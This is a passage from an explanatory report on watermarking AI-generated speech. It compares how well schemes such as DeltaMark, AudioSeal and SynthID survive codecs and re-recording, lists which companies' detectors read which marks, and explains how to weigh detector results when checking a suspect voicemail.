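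DeltaMark is the clearest test of whether latents are a better place to put a watermark. It adds a pattern to EnCodec's latents that depends only on the message, and the unchanged codec turns the result into sound. Brulec and colleagues trained one version without ever running marked clips through EnCodec again. That version still detected 87% of marked clips after four further passes, close to the 89% for the version that did have such training and far above AudioSeal's 11%. The mark's survival seems to depend mostly on its location in the latents.

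Every clip has to go through EnCodec to receive DeltaMark's watermark. EnCodec alone lowers the PESQ speech-quality score to 3.89, and the watermark lowers it further to 3.32. DeltaMark's detector also wrongly flagged 15% of unmarked clips with added white noise, which would make it hard to use on a large platform.

NeuMark hides its message across eight layers of another codec's latents, and its PESQ scores are the lowest in the table. Much of the quality loss comes from the codec. In a gentler version of NeuMark, the marked speech scored 2.50 against the original recording but 4.36 against an unmarked copy that had gone through the same codec. The second score is the relevant one for a voice generator that already produces its speech with this codec, because customers would never hear the speech without it. A follow-up, *NeuMark-Native* (October 2026), builds the mark into text-to-speech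 generation.

Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off within a single latent design in *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness*. As they emphasized EnCodec more in training, the share of message bits that survived it rose from 78.8% to 95.6% and then 97.1%, while PESQ fell from 3.73 to 3.51 and then 3.43. Even at 97.1%, all 32 bits of a message would be right only about 39% of the time if errors were independent. When the team reduced the audio to 16,000 samples per second before applying EnCodec, recovery dropped almost to chance.

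Juvela's best version, trained with both Mimi and SNAC, had almost no effect on sound quality, and 26 listeners rated its clips about the same as the originals. But it was less reliable in more common conditions. It found 97% of untouched marked clips and 87% after MP3 compression at 32 kbps, while AudioSeal found all of them in both cases. In simulated room echo, it found 25%, compared with AudioSeal's 82%. Passing clips through two neural codecs in a row cut its detection rate to 51%.

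A company choosing a watermark today would have to guess what will happen to its clips. AudioSeal is still a better choice than Juvela's version for speech that will mostly be compressed as MP3 and occasionally played through a loudspeaker. If neural codecs become common on platforms, CRAW looks the most promising of these designs, although nobody outside the team appears to have tested it yet.

### Playing a clip aloud and recording it again

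Re-recording removes signed metadata because the recording is a new file. A watermark might survive, but re-recording distorts the sound in several ways at once. A phone's small loudspeaker reproduces little bass, and most of AudioSeal's mark is in the low frequencies. Walls and furniture reflect the sound, so the microphone also picks up many delayed, quieter copies, which spread the mark out in time. The microphone picks up some frequencies more strongly than others, and the room adds background noise. The clocks in the playback and recording devices also run at slightly different rates, which slightly changes the audio's speed.

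The available figures for re-recording mostly cover echo. O'Reilly and colleagues and Juvela both used measurements of how real rooms reflect sound to add echo to clips by computer. WavMark scored 98% and 100% in the two studies, while AudioSeal's detector found 96% of marked clips in one and 82% in the other. Real re-recording would probably give lower figures, because the simulations left out the loudspeaker, background noise and clock error. O'Reilly and colleagues note that re-recording is likely to combine echo, noise and filtering, which may make detection harder than any one of them alone.

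At least one watermark, DeAR (2023), is designed to survive re-recording. O'Reilly and colleagues cite it but did not test it, so their results don't show how it compares with AudioSeal or whether it also withstands neural codecs. Better evidence would be useful now that the EU's Code of Practice calls for marks that survive re-recording where feasible.

### SynthID's missing test results

When Google launched SynthID for audio, it said it had designed the mark to remain detectable after added noise, MP3 compression and speed changes, but it does not appear to have published detection rates for any of them. O'Reilly's team, Juvela and the CRAW, NeuMark and DeltaMark papers did not test SynthID either. The same uncertainty applies to SynthID marks from Google's partners, including ElevenLabs. Google's list also leaves out neural codecs and re-recording, and AudioSeal's record shows that a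 mark can pass every MP3 test and still fail badly on other tests.

These results all concern changes that could happen to a clip by accident. O'Reilly and colleagues found that someone who wants to remove a watermark can often do so without knowing which scheme produced it.

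## Checking a suspect recording

A watermark helps a listener only if the company that generated the voice added one and the listener can use the matching detector. For ElevenLabs speech, neither was true before June 2026.

### Which companies mark their audio

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023), leading AI companies voluntarily committed to help people recognise AI-generated "audio or visual content" through provenance information, watermarking or both. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the seven companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The group did not include ElevenLabs, whose engine someone used six months later to make the fake Biden call.

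Four of the companies that matter most for audio now stand as follows:

| Company | Marked audio | Start | Public tools that read the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Music and speech from Google's AI tools | November 2023 | Gemini, Search, Chrome, SynthID Detector |
| OpenAI | Supported speech from GPT-Live | July 2026 | OpenAI's checker, SynthID Detector |
| ElevenLabs | Speech by free users first, then other audio | June 2026 | ElevenLabs' Audio Detector |
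| Meta | Unclear which audio products | Unclear | Meta's checker |

Google has the longest record of watermarking audio. By its own count, it had marked 60,000 years' worth by May 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*).

OpenAI had already watermarked audio from Voice Engine, its voice-cloning model, but it did not add SynthID to its mass-market voice product until three years after the White House commitments. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a system that speaks in preset voices and has safeguards against imitating real people, so the system's watermark will seldom help in checking a suspected voice clone.

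Meta published AudioSeal for others to use, but it marks content from its own tools with a watermark called Content Seal, according to the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters. Meta's checker accepts audio files, which suggests that at least some audio from those tools carries the mark. Meta does not appear to have listed which products add it.

ElevenLabs began by watermarking text-to-speech clips made by free users. Fletcher, in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, promised to cover all the company's audio "over the coming weeks". A later help page, *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*, added "select paid features" to the list and gave July 2026 as the date for the remaining subscription tiers and products, including music and dubbing. ElevenLabs does not appear to have confirmed that it finished. The EU's deadline of 2 December for existing systems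 gave it a strong reason to, but a paid customer's clip from this autumn may not have a watermark. Which watermark the company now uses is also slightly uncertain, because its newer help pages no longer name SynthID.

Even after a full rollout, some audio from ElevenLabs would have no watermark. Audio made before June 2026 has none, and the company generally does not mark the output of other developers' models that it offers through its service.

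Open models leave a larger gap because watermarking works only if whoever runs the generator cooperates, as an expert explains in the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the experts*. Meta gives away its watermarking software under a permissive licence, which makes marking easy for willing developers but doesn't stop others from leaving their audio unmarked.

### Why there are so many detectors

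ElevenLabs adopted Google's technology, but neither company's public tools cover the other's audio. ElevenLabs warns that its Audio Detector will not find SynthID marks from Google, NVIDIA or OpenAI. Its *How can I check whether a piece of audio was generated* lists Gemini, Search and Chrome as unable to read ElevenLabs' marks, and the SynthID Detector's list of covered companies does not include ElevenLabs.

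The companies have not explained this in detail. A detector generally looks for one particular signal, and two companies can use the same method to hide different signals. AudioSeal's detector, for instance, was trained alongside a generator to detect that generator's marks. A benefit of separate signals is that they show which company's AI made a clip, which Fletcher gives as a reason for ElevenLabs to have its own detector.

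Google's SynthID Detector, a website opened to the public in October 2026, can read marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow. Simons (2026) explains in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that listeners previously had to try each company's tool, because Gemini recognised only Google's marks and OpenAI's site recognised only OpenAI's. The EU's interoperability deadline in February 2027 may lead to more sharing of this kind.

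Most companies run their detectors on their own servers instead of letting people download them. This keeps the detector's weights from attackers and lets the company limit how often people use the tool. With unlimited checks, an attacker could edit a marked clip slightly, test it, and repeat until the detector no longer found the watermark. Google bans automated bulk checking on its portal, and OpenAI sets strict rate limits and forbids users from probing for ways to remove the watermark.

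The uploaded recording might be sensitive, such as a private voicemail or a journalist's evidence. Google deletes uploads after the check but keeps a fingerprint of each one for 24 hours. Users must also sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. ElevenLabs requires at least a free account for its Audio Detector.

None of these companies appears to have published error rates for its audio watermark. Rijo cites a true positive rate of 99.72% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but Google's researchers measured those rates on a version of SynthID for images. Google concedes that its detector can, very rarely, find a watermark in a file that never had one.

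### ElevenLabs' classifier and Audio Detector

ElevenLabs launched its AI Speech Classifier in 2023, three years before the company had a watermark. The company says the tool recognises only speech from older ElevenLabs models, and now calls it a legacy tool.

The Audio Detector, released in June 2026, searches for ElevenLabs' watermark first and runs the classifier if it finds none. Either method can produce a positive result. Using both broadens the tool's coverage, but the classifier could raise a false alarm on any unmarked recording. A user who sees a positive result should check which method produced it, if the tool shows this, because a watermark is much stronger evidence.

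When ElevenLabs launched the classifier, it claimed over 99% accuracy on unmodified audio and over 90% on clips that had been through a codec or had an echo. It warned that further editing would lower accuracy. Its current documentation, *Audio detector*, gives 99% precision and 80% recall, and only for unmodified files.

One 99% figure is accuracy, the share of all clips that the tool judges correctly, and the other is precision, the share of flagged clips that did come from ElevenLabs. A classifier with 99% precision can still miss one ElevenLabs clip in five. The current figures imply an accuracy of about 90% on a test with equal numbers of ElevenLabs and other clips. For accuracy to reach 99%, fewer than about one test clip in 20 would have to come from ElevenLabs.

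Either ElevenLabs's classifier has become worse or the company tested it differently. Newer speech models that the classifier can't recognise could explain a decline. ElevenLabs does not describe either test, and the 80% figure can't apply to those newer models if the tool doesn't work on them.

### What 99% precision means in practice

Precision depends on how many of the tested clips really came from ElevenLabs, and the company does not give that number. Suppose it used 1,000 ElevenLabs clips and 1,000 others. At 80% recall, the classifier flags 800 of the ElevenLabs clips. For 99% of all flags to be correct, it must wrongly flag about eight of the others:

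$$\frac{800}{800 + 8.08} \approx 0.99$$

That makes the false positive rate about 0.8%.

Suppose a platform runs the same classifier on a million uploads, of which 1,000 came from ElevenLabs. It again finds 800 of them, but it also wrongly flags about 0.8% of the other 999,000 clips, or roughly 8,070. Only 800 of about 8,870 flags are correct, so precision falls from 99% to about 9%.

For a single recording, the platform's mix is replaced by the prior probability, which is how likely the clip seemed to have come from ElevenLabs before anyone ran the tool. Under the same assumption, a positive result multiplies the odds by 99 and a negative result divides them by about five.

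| Probability before the check | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 92% | 2% |
| 50% | 99% | 17% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 64% |

A positive result is strong evidence that a clip came from ElevenLabs if the clip already looked suspicious, but weak evidence if it was a random upload. Negative results are less helpful. If the chances were even before the test, a clip that tests negative still has about a one-in-six chance of having come from ElevenLabs. It could also have been made by another company's system.

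These results depend heavily on the assumed mix of clips in the test. If only a tenth of ElevenLabs' test clips were its own, 99% precision would imply a false positive rate of about 0.09%. The platform would then get about 900 false alarms, and precision there would be 47%. A published false positive rate would remove this uncertainty and be more useful than the precision figure to anyone who checks recordings in bulk.

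### An order for the checks

Google asks for the highest-quality version of a file and OpenAI recommends the original, so it is best to get the file from the person who first received or posted it. A recording of a phone's loudspeaker is a last resort. Trimming can also hurt the check, since OpenAI warns that a clip may be too short for its checker.

The next step is to check for signed metadata, which takes seconds and can give the most detail. ElevenLabs uses C2PA metadata as well as its watermark. OpenAI uses C2PA for images but not for audio, so its speech won't have this metadata.

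The next step is to try Google's SynthID Detector, ElevenLabs' Audio Detector and Meta's checker, which together cover the watermarks of the companies in the table above. OpenAI's own site adds little for audio after the SynthID Detector, because both check for the same mark. Anyone with some technical skill can also run AudioSeal's public detector. A hit from that detector shows only that somebody applied AudioSeal, because anyone can download the generator and mark any recording with it.

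A classifier comes after these checks because its result is a statistical guess. Running ElevenLabs' standalone classifier after a negative result from the Audio Detector adds nothing, because the Audio Detector has already used it. Another company's classifier would add evidence, provided the company publishes error rates for similar audio.

Investigators can also trace who sent the recording, where it first appeared, and whether the supposed speaker recalls saying it. They can start immediately, and should if records might disappear.

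| Check | What a positive result supports | What a negative result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | The named signer vouched for this origin, and nobody has changed the signed content since | Almost nothing, because many apps remove metadata |
| Watermark detector | The clip, or the flagged part of it, very probably came from that company's tools | The detector found no readable mark from the companies it covers |
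| ElevenLabs' classifier | The clip is more likely to be from ElevenLabs than it seemed before | An older ElevenLabs model is somewhat less likely |
| Source of the recording | A particular person or account sent it, or the speaker confirms or denies it | The origin remains unknown |

Metadata with a signature that fails the check belongs in neither column, and OpenAI's *Content provenance* advises against relying on it.

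A positive watermark result does not show who typed the script, and OpenAI tells users not to infer an account or an individual from it. The result may also apply to only part of the recording. Google's detector marks the segments where it finds a watermark, so a reporter can say that AI generated or edited those segments and keep investigating the rest.

### A voicemail like the New Hampshire one

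Suppose a voter receives a voicemail in which a politician's cloned voice tells people to skip a primary. The voter can check the advice with the local election office without analyzing the audio, but finding out who cloned the voice is harder.

The voter should export the voicemail as a file. The file will contain no C2PA manifest from the generator, because a phone call transmits only sound. If the caller used one of ElevenLabs' own models, ElevenLabs probably added a watermark to the speech. The company claims the watermark survives compression, trimming and speed changes, but it has not published a detection rate for phone calls.

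If the Audio Detector finds the watermark, the voicemail very probably contains speech from ElevenLabs. That would not prove deception, since a campaign might clone its own candidate's voice with permission. The politician's office would have to say whether the clone was authorized, as the White House did in 2024.

A negative result would mean very little. The phone line may have destroyed the watermark, or the caller may have used an unmarked model. The classifier offers little help because it recognises only older ElevenLabs speech, and its 80% recall applies to unmodified files. If the phone line only halved that recall to 40% and left the false positive rate unchanged, a clip that had a 50% chance of being from ElevenLabs before the test would still have a 38% chance after a negative result. An accurate report would say that the tools found no evidence either way. A newspaper that wrote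 "detector finds no sign of AI" would mislead its readers.

Investigators, unlike the voter, can ask the dialling company for the audio file its customer supplied, which has not yet passed through a phone line. In New Hampshire, the magician had also emailed such a file to Kramer. A watermark in that copy would point to ElevenLabs, which says it can trace its audio to the user who generated it. Investigators could then demand the account details and compare them with the name they found through the carriers' records.
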